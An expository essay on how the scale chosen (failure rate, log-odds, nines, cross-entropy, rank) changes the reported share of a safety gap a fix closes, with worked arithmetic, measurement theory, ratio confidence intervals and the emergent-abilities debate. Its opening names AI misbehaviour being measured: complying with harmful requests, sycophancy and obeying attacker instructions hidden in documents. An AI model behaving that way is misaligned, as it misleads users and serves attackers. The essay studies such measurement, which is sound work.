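# How the choice of scale changes the measured fraction of a safety gap closed

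## The gap fraction and the four scales it can be measured on

Researchers can measure how often an AI model misbehaves, for example by complying with a harmful request, agreeing with a user's mistake, or following an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. Some alignment research looks for training methods that lower these rates. Researchers often report the percentage of the gap that a method closes between the original model and some safer standard. This percentage depends on the scale on which they measure the gap.

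Take a model that misbehaves in 40% of trials. A fix brings this down to 10%. A second model, which serves as the standard, misbehaves in 1%. The model before the fix is the *baseline* (in studies that count progress from a weaker system, the weaker system is the baseline). The second model is the *reference*, meaning the system or score that counts as the gap fully closed. The *gap fraction* is then

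gap fraction = (score after the fix − baseline score) / (reference score − baseline score)

with all three scores on one scale. A value of 0 means that the fix achieved nothing, 1 means that the fixed model matches the reference, and a negative value means that it got worse. It makes no difference whether high scores are good or bad, since reversing the scale flips the sign of both differences. The case is invented, and all the figures for it below are own arithmetic from 40%, 10% and 1%.

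### Failure rate

The failure rate is the share of trials in which the model behaves unsafely or answers wrongly, so it equals one minus the accuracy. Its unit is the percentage point, or one more bad trial in every hundred. Every point counts equally, so going from 40% to 39% counts for as much as going from 2% to 1%. Some safety studies report the failure rate directly. For example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports the results of an automated fine-tuning agent as safety failure rates on problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias.

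For the worked case:

(10 − 40) / (1 − 40) = −30 / −39 = 0.77

On this scale the fix closed 77% of the gap.

### Log-odds, and the logarithm of the failure rate

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A model that behaves safely in 60% of trials has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of safety. At 90% the odds are 9, and at 99% they are 99. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. It is zero at 50% and has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Adding one to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, whatever the starting point. This would raise a model's rate of safe behaviour from 50% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.6%.

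The three models have log-odds of safe behaviour of 0.405, 2.197 and 4.595, so:

(2.197 − 0.405) / (4.595 − 0.405) = 1.792 / 4.190 = 0.43

The drop from 77% to 43% follows from the odds. The fix multiplied them by 6, from 1.5 to 9, and reaching the reference would take a further factor of 11. A logarithm turns factors into distances, so more than half of the gap remains on the log-odds scale.

A close relative of this scale takes the logarithm of the failure rate alone. Engineers use it when they count "nines": a system that works 99.9% of the time has three. *Nines of Reliability*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, gives the formula k = −log(1 − p), with the logarithm in base 10, so that one unit is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Its exercise compares two improvements of one percentage point. Going from 62% to 63% reliability gains 0.012 nines, and going from 98% to 99% gains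 0.301, which the textbook calls about 25 times more meaningful. (The factor of 25 is arithmetic. "Meaningful" is a further claim, and it needs an argument about what failures cost.) In the worked case the three models have 0.398, 1 and 2 nines:

(1 − 0.398) / (2 − 0.398) = 0.602 / 1.602 = 0.38

The fix cut failures by a factor of 4, where the reference sits a factor of 40 below the baseline.

The two logarithmic scales nearly agree close to perfect safety, where the reference model has base-10 log-odds of 1.996 and 2 nines. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, notes that base-10 log-odds, rounded towards zero, roughly give the number of nines. The scales differ more at the unsafe end, where the baseline has base-10 log-odds of only 0.176 but 0.398 nines. The fix therefore covers more distance from the baseline on the log-odds scale, which is why the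 fraction of the gap closed is 43% on that scale and 38% on the nines scale.

Safety work also uses ratios of failure rates without taking logarithms. *AILuminate* (2025), the risk benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons, measures the percentage of a system's responses that violate its rules and, for most of its grades, divides this by the percentage for a reference system. A system with half the reference's rate or less earns "Very Good", and one with three times the rate or more earns "Poor". The top grade instead requires that at most 0.1% of responses violate the rules. If the 1% model were the reference in such a scheme, the baseline would have 40 times its rate and the fixed model 10 times. Both would get "Poor", even though the fix removed three-quarters of the failures.

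### Cross-entropy loss

Cross-entropy loss uses the probability that the model gave to the correct or safe answer, whereas a failure rate counts outcomes. The loss is the average of −ln of that probability over all trials. A trial's loss is 0 if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Each one-unit increase in the average loss divides the geometric mean of these probabilities by e. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), like many other papers, fine-tunes models by minimizing this loss.

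Failure rates alone do not determine the loss, so the worked case needs an assumption, namely that every trial has the same probability of a safe answer: 0.6 at the baseline, 0.9 after the fix and 0.99 for the reference. The losses are then 0.511, 0.105 and 0.010:

(0.105 − 0.511) / (0.010 − 0.511) = −0.406 / −0.501 = 0.81

This is close to the 77% for the failure rate because −ln(1 − q) is almost equal to q when the failure rate q is small. The fixed model and the reference therefore have nearly the same values on both scales. The baseline differs more, with a failure rate of 0.40 and a loss of 0.51.

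This result depends heavily on the assumption, though. Suppose the fixed model instead fails 1% of the time on nine prompts in ten and 91% of the time on the tenth. Its overall failure rate is still 10%, but its average loss is now 0.250, because the logarithm makes the loss on the tenth prompt very large. With the other two models unchanged, the gap fraction falls to 52%. Calculating the fraction in cross-entropy therefore requires the model's probabilities, not just a published failure rate.

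### Rank

A rank scale uses only order, such as a model's place among a fixed set of models. Suppose that ten comparison models have failure rates of 35, 30, 22, 15, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5%. All ten do better than the baseline. Six do better than the fixed model, and none does better than the reference:

(6 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 0.40

One unit is one model overtaken, however far ahead that model was. Many leaderboards report the same information as a win rate, the share of the other models that a model beats. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, proves that average win rate is a linear function of average rank. Here the win rates are 0%, 40% and 100%, and the gap fraction is again 40%.

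Ranks work for any mixture of tests. HELM, a large benchmark of language models, orders them by mean win rate over 16 core scenarios, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes, so no scenario can dominate merely because its metric has a wide range. But a model's rank also depends on the other models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a model's win rate can fall while its own metric value stays the same, because a competitor has moved above it. The gap fraction in the worked case also depends on the comparison models. If ten more are added, with failure rates between 10% and 40%, the fix reduces the number doing better from twenty to six, which makes the gap fraction 70% even though the fixed model is unchanged.

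It may also be wrong to subtract ranks at all. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that treating ordinal scores as if their intervals were equal produces systematic errors, including effects that come out in the wrong order, and that collecting more data cannot fix them. The paper discusses judges who rate answers on scales such as 1 to 10, but a gap fraction computed from ranks makes the same assumption, since it divides one difference in rank by another.

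### One fix, five percentages

| Scale | Baseline | After the fix | Reference | Gap fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 40% | 10% | 1% | 77% |
| Log-odds of safe behaviour | 0.405 | 2.197 | 4.595 | 43% |
| Logarithm of the failure rate, in nines | 0.398 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Cross-entropy loss (equal probability in every trial) | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.010 | 81% |
| Rank (number of comparison models doing better) | 10 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

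Measured data can show the same kind of spread. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to safety, measures how fast language models' data-analysis code runs. It places each solution between the slowest and the fastest running time for its task, which amounts to a gap fraction with the slowest time as baseline and the fastest as reference. The benchmark's human-validated reference solutions score 91.9% on raw running time, 86.6% on the logarithm of running time and 79.0% by rank. The order of the models hardly changed with the scale. Its rank correlation with the order on the logarithmic scale, which would be 1 for identical orders, was 0.994 for raw time and 0.961 for rank. But the spacing changed a lot, with the median correct solution from a language model scoring 0.93 on raw time and 0.74 on the logarithm. *DSEffi-Bench* adopted the logarithm because running times on a single task can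 differ widely, and because equal multiples of speed then earn equal credit. This justification rests on what the benchmark's users care about, so a safety study would need its own justification for the scale it chooses.

### Why studies report fractions

Researchers often report the fraction alongside raw scores because raw scores from different tests cannot be combined directly. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, sets the worst model to 0 and the best to 1 before building a single leaderboard, because its raw metrics differ in scale and direction between competitions. The fraction also accounts for different starting points. A cut of five percentage points removes most of the failures of a model that fails 6% of the time, but few of the failures of one that fails 60% of the time. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Lang and colleagues improved accuracy by 18.6 points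 from a baseline of 64.7% in one experiment and by 6.8 points from a baseline of 83.8% in another, with a reference of 93.4% in both. The first gain closed 65% of the gap to the reference, and the second, though smaller in points, closed 71%.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the gap fraction as *performance gap recovered*, for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, uses the term *safety headroom closed* for the gap fraction with a perfect benchmark score as the reference. Anthropic uses this measure to put ten very different kinds of failure on one chart, with 26% to 96% of the gap closed. Studies also measure performance gap recovered on different scales. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines it in terms of excess risk, roughly the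 amount by which a model's expected error exceeds the lowest attainable, while other studies use accuracy.

Problems with either end point also affect the fraction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rescaling benchmark results between a lower and an upper reference score, and replacing the upper one with scores from stronger models as development went on. The report cautions that the combined scores are directly comparable only when the references are the same. In the worked case, using a reference with a 5% failure rate instead of 1% would raise the fraction on the failure-rate scale from 77% to 86%.

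Small gaps make the fraction noisy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises this concern about a test of 500 mathematics problems, where each problem counts for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. With a baseline of 11.4% and a reference of 19.6%, one more or one fewer correct answer shifts the gap fraction by 2.4 percentage points (own arithmetic: 0.2 / 8.2). If the baseline is better than the reference, there is no gap to close. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) left the fraction blank for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, where the supposedly weak model scored 0.894 and the reference 0.891.

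Careful reporting can mostly handle these problems by printing the end points next to the fraction. The choice of scale is harder to handle, because all five percentages in the table are correct and describe the same model after the same fix. A developer could announce that 81% of the gap is closed, a critic could answer that 62% of it remains, and both would be correct. Which of these percentages, if any, measures how much safer the system has become?

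## What the mathematics says a change of scale can and cannot alter

Some properties of a gap fraction are the same on every scale, while others depend on which scale the researcher picked, and simple algebra can distinguish them. The gap fraction is (f − b) / (r − b), where b is the baseline score, f is the score after the fix and r is the reference score. Examples without a named source are invented, and their figures were calculated for this report from the rates given.

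### Straight-line rescalings leave the fraction alone

Suppose that every score m becomes a·m + c, where a is not zero. The constant c drops out of both differences, and a cancels:

((a·f + c) − (a·b + c)) / ((a·r + c) − (a·b + c)) = a(f − b) / a(r − b) = (f − b) / (r − b)

The gap fraction is the same whether results are given as percentages or proportions, as failure rate or accuracy, or as natural or base-10 log-odds. It is also the same for expected error and the excess risk in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, which is expected error minus a constant.

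No other kind of rescaling preserves every gap fraction. Let T be a rescaling that does, and hold b and r fixed. Then for every score f,

(T(f) − T(b)) / (T(r) − T(b)) = (f − b) / (r − b)

and so T(f) = T(b) + k(f − b), where k = (T(r) − T(b)) / (r − b) is a constant. This is the equation of a straight line. Any rescaling with a bend in it must change the fraction for at least some fixes.

The bend also determines whether the fraction rises or falls. At a safe-behaviour rate p, the slope of the log-odds is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4.2 at 60%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. One percentage point just below the 99% reference therefore adds about 24 times as much to the log-odds as one just above the 60% baseline. The fix that cuts failures from 40% to 10% covers the part of the gap where each point adds less, so its fraction drops from 77% to 43%. Cross-entropy bends slightly the other way if every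 trial has the same probability of a safe answer. The size of its slope is 1/p, which falls from 1.67 to 1.01 between the baseline and the reference, so the fraction rises from 77% to 81%.

If a scale gets steadily steeper from baseline to reference, its curve lies below the straight line joining the two end points, so the fraction closed is lower than on the failure-rate scale. A researcher who doesn't know the right scale but is confident that each percentage point matters more as failures become rarer can therefore treat the failure-rate figure of 77% as an upper bound.

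### Scale types

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) gave results of this kind a general setting in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which classified scales according to the transformations that leave them equally useful. Mineral hardness is an ordinal scale, so any increasing function of the numbers would serve as well. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is an interval scale, which permits only transformations of the form a·x + c. Length is a ratio scale, where only the unit can change. Nominal scales, such as the numbers on football shirts, are only labels. Stevens judged a statistic by whether it stays the same under the transformations its scale permits.

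A gap fraction is a ratio of two intervals. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) note in *Basic Measurement Theory* that the ratio of any two intervals on an interval scale does not depend on the unit or the zero point. On an ordinal scale, the gap fraction can change when the scores are rescaled, even if their order stays the same.

Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, class relative frequencies as absolute, meaning that not even the unit can be changed. A failure rate is a relative frequency, so "The fix removed 77% of the difference in failure rate" is true or false regardless of convention. But Pedersen and colleagues distinguish an index from the attribute behind it. In their example, the share of words that people recall falls by 0.16 over time after thorough learning and by 0.30 after light learning. Recall rates did fall faster after light learning, but we can't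 infer that memory strength did too, because few scientists would assume more than an order-preserving link between memory strength and recall. Saying "The fix closed 77% of the safety gap" involves the same inference from index to attribute, unless "safety" just means the failure rate.

Pedersen and colleagues recount that critics of Stevens's rules deny that scale types restrict statistical inference at all, arguing that statistical methods apply to numbers regardless of where the numbers came from. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results. This dispute is about which calculations researchers may perform and does not affect the algebra, so a critic of Stevens who computes the fraction in log-odds will also get 43%.

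### Any percentage between 0 and 100 is available

A monotone transformation keeps the order of all scores but may stretch some intervals more than others. Suppose a fix scores f, strictly between the baseline b and the reference r. For any t between 0 and 1, some monotone transformation makes the gap fraction equal to t. One such transformation sends b to 0, f to t and r to 1, and is linear between these points. Its two segments have slopes t / (f − b) and (1 − t) / (r − f), which have the same sign, so the order of scores is intact. On the new scale the gap fraction is (t − 0) / (1 − 0) = t.

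A smooth change of scale can also change the fraction greatly. Let x be the fraction of the gap closed on the failure-rate scale, which is 0.769 for the fix that lowers the failure rate from 40% to 10%. If the new score is x raised to a power, a power of 8.8 changes this fix's fraction from 77% to 10%, and a power of 0.038 changes it to 99%.

The construction shows that if only the order of the three models is known, the percentage could be anything between 0 and 100. Narrowing that range requires a reason for spacing the scores in a particular way. This does not make all scales equally reasonable, and the 8.8th power would not be a reasonable measure of safety.

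Leaderboard ranks impose a spacing without any such reason. If n comparison models lie between the baseline and the reference, and the fix overtakes k of them, its rank fraction is k/n. The choice of comparison models therefore determines the transformation, which is why adding ten of them could move the worked case from 40% to 70%. Scores that use peers only as end points depend less on which peers are included. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) places each organisation's efficiency with AI tokens between the worst and the best observed. Adding an organisation between these two would leave the others' normalised values unchanged, but a new best or worst performer would shift them.

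### What every scale agrees on

A strictly monotone transformation T cannot change whether a fix made progress, whether it passed the reference, or which of two fixes did better when they share a baseline and a reference. Suppose that higher scores are safer on both scales and that the reference is safer than the baseline. If the fix's score f is above the baseline score b, then T(f) is above T(b), so the fraction is positive on both scales. If f is above the reference score r, then T(f) is above T(r), so the fraction exceeds 1 on both scales. If one fix scores higher than another, it also scores higher after the transformation, and its fraction remains larger because both fractions are calculated by subtracting the same T(b) and dividing by the same positive T(r) − T(b).

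"Strictly" is needed because a rank scale can create ties between fixes, though it cannot reverse their order. With the ten comparison models from the worked case, every fix that leaves a failure rate between 8% and 15% moves the model past the same four models and closes 40% of the gap on that scale.

When two fixes start from different baselines, a change of scale can change which one closes more of the gap. Suppose fix A cuts failures from 40% to 10%, fix B cuts them from 5% to 2%, and the reference failure rate is 1% for both. Measured by failure rate, A closes 77% of its gap and B closes 3/4 = 75%. B's log-odds of safe behaviour are 2.944 at the baseline, 3.892 after the fix and 4.595 at the reference, so on that scale B closes 0.948 / 1.651 = 57% of its gap, while A closes 43%.

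| Scale | Fix A (40% → 10%) | Fix B (5% → 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 77% | 75% |
| Cross-entropy loss (equal probability in every trial) | 81% | 75% |
| Log-odds | 43% | 57% |
| Logarithm of the failure rate | 38% | 57% |

Which of the two fixes comes out ahead therefore depends on the scale. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports the performance gap recovered for strong models trained by several different weak models, and comments that its variation across the weak models gives no meaningful insight. Each weak model is a different baseline, so even the order of those fractions could depend on the scale.

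The number of gaps counted as closed can also depend on the scale. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) trained language models on different mixtures of problems from five reasoning domains, then used further fine-tuning to try to even out the resulting differences. Of 240 gaps between pairs of domains, the fine-tuning closed none by a criterion of 5 percentage points and 30 by a ratio criterion of 10%. The criteria may differ in strictness as well as scale, so the counts only illustrate how much the result can depend on the definition of "closed".

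A change of scale cannot reverse the ranking of two fixes if one starts from a worse baseline and ends at a better score, as long as both have the same reference and neither passes it. The share of the gap that remains is (r − f) / (r − b), where r is the reference, f the final score and b the baseline. The fix with the worse start has the smaller numerator and the larger denominator on every scale, so it always closes a larger share. For example, with a reference failure rate of 1%, going from 40% to 2% closes more of the gap than going from 5% to 3%, both in failure rate (97% against 50%) and in log-odds (83% against 32%).

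Psychologists call this pattern a crossover interaction. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as when forgetting seems faster under one condition than another. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered a hypothetical experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and drew four curves that might link the quality of stored information to the probability of a correct response. Under two of the curves, forgetting is faster in the condition where recall dropped more. Under the third, the rates of forgetting are equal, and under the fourth, the order is reversed. All four curves support the conclusions that one condition gives better memory and that memory fades. Researchers who assume nothing about the curve except that it is monotone can interpret an interaction only if it crosses over.

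Knowing that a curve bends in only one direction makes more interactions interpretable, much as it gave the upper bound of 77% above. Loftus found that assuming an S-shaped curve does not help, because such a curve bends one way at the bottom and the other way at the top, as probability does when plotted against log-odds.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the point with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Researchers usually notice scaling problems when scores are close to a floor or ceiling, but Wagenmakers and colleagues regard those cases as symptoms of a more general problem and construct an example with response times that are near neither. A safety study can therefore have the problem even when its failure rates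 are well above zero.

Both kinds of interaction appear in *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether 16 language models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. The simulated users write in 24 communication styles. When Harfi, Salimi and colleagues converted pass rates to log-odds and plotted them against the difficulty of the style, the models lay on roughly parallel lines (the slopes have a standard deviation of up to 0.27 on most measures and 0.36 on one). A harder style lowers each model's log-odds by a similar amount, so rescaling removes much of the apparent difference in how sensitive the models' pass rates are to style. No rescaling can remove the interaction between model and type of test, because the ranking of the models changes. Qwen3.5-397B led all models at inferring a need from a single early detail, with 72.9%, but scored only 17.0%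 at offering something useful after the user had signed off, where GPT-5.5 led with 37.2%.

### A reference with no failures

Some studies use a perfect score as the reference, as safety headroom closed does. This works on the failure-rate scale, where a fix that lowers the rate from 40% to 10% closes 30/40 = 75% of the gap. But the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite, so the gap is infinite too. The same fix covers a distance of 1.792 and therefore closes 0% of the gap, as does every other fix that leaves any failures. A fix that leaves none gives infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. The logarithm of the failure rate has the same problem.

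The fraction approaches zero slowly as the reference failure rate falls. In log-odds, the fix that cuts the failure rate from 40% to 10% closes 43% of the gap at a reference rate of 1%, 28% at 0.1%, 20% at 0.01%, and still 13% at one failure in a million.

A reference model that happened not to fail during a test is a different case, since its true failure rate may well be above zero. The usual correction adds half a failure and half a success to the counts, so that k failures in n trials give log-odds of ln((n − k + ½) / (k + ½)). With no failures this equals ln(2n + 1), which is 5.994 for 200 trials and 8.294 for 2,000. Leaving the baseline and the fixed model uncorrected, the fractions are

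1.792 / (5.994 − 0.405) = 0.32 for 200 reference trials

1.792 / (8.294 − 0.405) = 0.23 for 2,000 reference trials

Both lines use the same fix and baseline. Each further batch of clean reference trials pushes the fraction towards zero, whereas more data normally stabilises an estimate. The correction makes the result finite, but the size of that result depends largely on the number of trials.

A more informative approach is to calculate which failure rates the clean trials rule out. If a model's true failure rate is q, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% limit on q of 1.5% for 200 trials and 0.15% for 2,000. If the other two rates are exact, the gap fraction could be anywhere from 0% to 47% in the smaller test and from 0% to 29% in the larger one. A researcher who wants a single figure can instead set a target failure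 rate above zero. With a target of 0.1%, the fix closes 28% of the gap regardless of the number of trials, but the researcher has to justify choosing 0.1%.

### Averaging before or after rescaling

All the results so far concern rescaling one number per model. Cross-entropy loss works differently, because it takes the logarithm for each trial and averages afterwards. Take two prompts, and suppose that a model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.45 on both. After a fix the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.02. If an answer counts as wrong when the safe option has a probability below 0.5, the error rate falls from 100% to 50%. The mean cross-entropy rises:

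before: (0.799 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.80

after: (0.105 + 3.912) / 2 = 2.01

With a perfect score as the reference, the fix closes 50% of the gap in error rate but widens the gap in cross-entropy by 152%. A monotone transformation could not turn an improvement into a decline in this way. The two results are consistent because neither score is a function of the other.

Whether we average before or after taking the logarithm matters, even with the same logarithm and the same four probabilities. The average probability of a safe answer rises from 0.45 to 0.46, so the negative logarithm of the average falls from 0.80 to 0.78. However, the average of the negative logarithms rises to 2.01.

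Overconfidence causes the rise. On the second prompt, the fixed model gives the unsafe answer a probability of 98%. The error rate counts this as one mistake, as it would at 51%, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If the fixed model had given the safe answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it would have made the same single mistake with a loss of 0.70, below the 0.80 it started from.

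Weak-to-strong experiments could produce such a disagreement. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell harmless responses from harmful ones by minimising a divergence equivalent to cross-entropy, then scored them by accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5. The larger models tended to have larger calibration errors, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well. This is a reason to compute both cross-entropy and accuracy, but it does not show that cross-entropy would have led to a different conclusion, because calibration error can come from too little confidence as well as too much.

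A low mean loss guarantees a low error rate, but not the reverse. With two possible answers, every mistake at the 0.5 cut-off has a loss of at least ln 2 = 0.693, so the error rate can be at most the mean loss divided by 0.693. For example, if the mean loss is 0.105, the error rate is at most about 15%. The mean loss can be arbitrarily large even when the error rate is low, because there is no upper limit on the loss from a single confident mistake.

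Rescaling scores within each item can also change the results when researchers pool those scores across items. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease prediction, applied fourteen strictly increasing rescalings to a system's scores for the candidates for each input. All fourteen left the ranking of candidates, including the top choice, unchanged. But the study also used the raw score to separate right answers from wrong ones across inputs, and the rescalings affected how well this worked. Centring the scores within each input was alone enough to lower the measure of separation from 0.822 to 0.790, where 0.5 is chance.

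The average fraction of a gap closed across several tests also depends on whether the researcher averages the fractions or the failure rates. Suppose that a fix cuts failures from 40% to 10% on one test and from 4% to 3% on another, with a perfect score as the reference. It closes 75% and 25% of the two gaps, or 50% on average. If the researcher averages the failure rates first, they fall from 22% to 6.5%, and the fraction is 70%. Averaging the failure rates first weights each test by the size of its gap, whereas averaging the fractions weights the tests equally. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports the mean of the fractions for the individual weak models when a strong model learns from several weak ones.

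### Noise in the denominator

All three scores in a gap fraction are estimates, and dividing by the gap magnifies their errors. In one result from *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 becomes a gap fraction of 0.421 ± 0.042. The uncertainty grows by a factor of 4.7, as expected from dividing by a gap of about 21 points (own arithmetic: 0.009 / 0.042 = 0.21). This suggests that the calculation treated both end points of the gap as exact.

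When the gap is large compared with its error, a standard approximation works. Let s with a subscript be the standard error of each score, and let G be the gap fraction. If the three scores come from independent trials, then

standard error of G ≈ √(s_f² + (1 − G)²·s_b² + G²·s_r²) / |r − b|

For fix A, with 200 trials per model, the failure rates have standard errors of 3.5 percentage points for the baseline, 2.1 for the fixed model and 0.7 for the reference. The estimate that 77% of the gap was closed then has a standard error of 6 points. If the fraction closed is measured in log-odds instead, its standard error is 9 points. The reference model fails only twice in 200 trials, and the uncertainty in that count accounts for about 60% of the variance of the fraction closed in log-odds, compared with 5% in failure rate.

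The approximation is unreliable when the gap could plausibly be zero. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has neither an expected value nor a variance, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. The classic remedy is Fieller's method. For each candidate value ρ of the fraction, the researcher computes (f − b) − ρ(r − b), which should be zero if ρ is the true value, and keeps every ρ for which the result is not significantly different from zero. The values kept form an ordinary interval only if the denominator differs significantly from zero, and otherwise extend without limit.

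For fix B, with 200 trials per model, the baseline, the fixed model and the reference fail 10, 4 and 2 times. The approximation gives a 95% interval from 17% to 133%, which excludes zero and so seems to show that the fix reduced failures. Fieller's method gives −48% to 163%. This wider interval is more credible, since a drop from 10 failures to 4 is not significant at the 5% level. (Both calculations assume normally distributed errors, which is only roughly true for counts this small.) With 100 trials per model and the same failure rates, Fieller's method excludes no value. For fix A with 200 trials per model, the two methods nearly agree, at 65% to 89% and 64% to 88%.

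*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that always returns finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. Researchers often prefer such methods because an interval that excludes nothing looks like an error. Franz adds that the ordinary bootstrap, which recomputes the ratio on resampled data, has the same weakness. Reporting only the fractions with finite intervals does not help, because the confidence level among the reported cases can then be arbitrarily low. When a model is already fairly safe, and baseline and reference are a few points apart, a study may need many more trials before its gap fraction is informative on any scale.

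## Re-analyses of emergent abilities and the claim that the metric creates the jump

A dispute about how language models improve with size also involves the choice of scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, including many tasks on which the smaller models perform at chance. They call such abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that in many such cases the models improve steadily and the metric makes the improvement look sudden. The same effect could make a fix that brings steady progress look almost useless when a researcher computes its gap fraction.

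In one example from Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 scores almost nothing on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic until it has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA needs 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested trying a different architecture. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. Wei and colleagues warn that risks could emerge in the same way.

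"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considers whether the metric might be responsible for the jumps. Exact string match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, can hide gradual gains on long answers. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, cross-entropy loss was already improving in small models whose scores were close to chance. But the paper describes the metric as an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. The smooth loss curves also couldn't be used to predict the model size at which a jump would come.

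### How steady gains per token become a jump

Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start from the common finding that the average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they assume a power law,

loss = (N / c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of getting a single token right, so p = exp(−(N / c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

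p × p × … × p = p^L

The effect of this power is small for short answers and large for long ones (own arithmetic):

| Probability that one token is right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.60 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

For a 20-token answer, most of the improvement in per-token accuracy happens while the exact-match score is still close to zero. A small test makes this improvement even harder to detect. A model with a per-token accuracy of p = 0.70 has a 92% chance of getting all of 100 such questions wrong (own arithmetic: (1 − 0.0008)^100), and would then appear to lack the ability entirely.

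Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo compare exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, this distance is roughly L(1 − p). It is linear in p, so it improves as steadily as p does. For multiple-choice questions, the usual metric gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can flip the score. They replace this metric with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, which changes gradually.

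### Three tests of the explanation

The first test used four GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models had above-chance exact-match accuracy. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

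This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for smoothness, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest (own arithmetic: 175 / 6.7), and a jump could be hidden between them. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also question whether token edit distance measures arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is one edit from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. They also object that the plot of accuracy on the larger test has a logarithmic axis. On some tasks, accuracy still climbs from below 10% to almost 100% at the largest size, but the axis makes this look no bigger than a climb from 1% to 10%.

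For the second test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo surveyed published results on BIG-Bench. If jumps came from the models, they reasoned, a task that shows a jump should show it under every reasonable metric. They looked for jumps with an existing "emergence score", which is positive when performance rises with size:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared difference between neighbouring model sizes)

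Of 39 BIG-Bench metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate, hand-annotated list, four metrics showed emergence, and over 92% of the jumps occurred under exact string match or the multiple-choice metric. The significance of that 92% depends on what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. The stronger evidence comes from LaMDA, for which model outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA showed jumps under the multiple-choice metric, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

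Berti and colleagues think that the survey's threshold, an emergence score above 100, was too high. They point out that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, despite an obvious jump. But 8.5 is also below the cut-off of 20 that they suggest, so the example mainly shows that the emergence score is unreliable when there are few model sizes.

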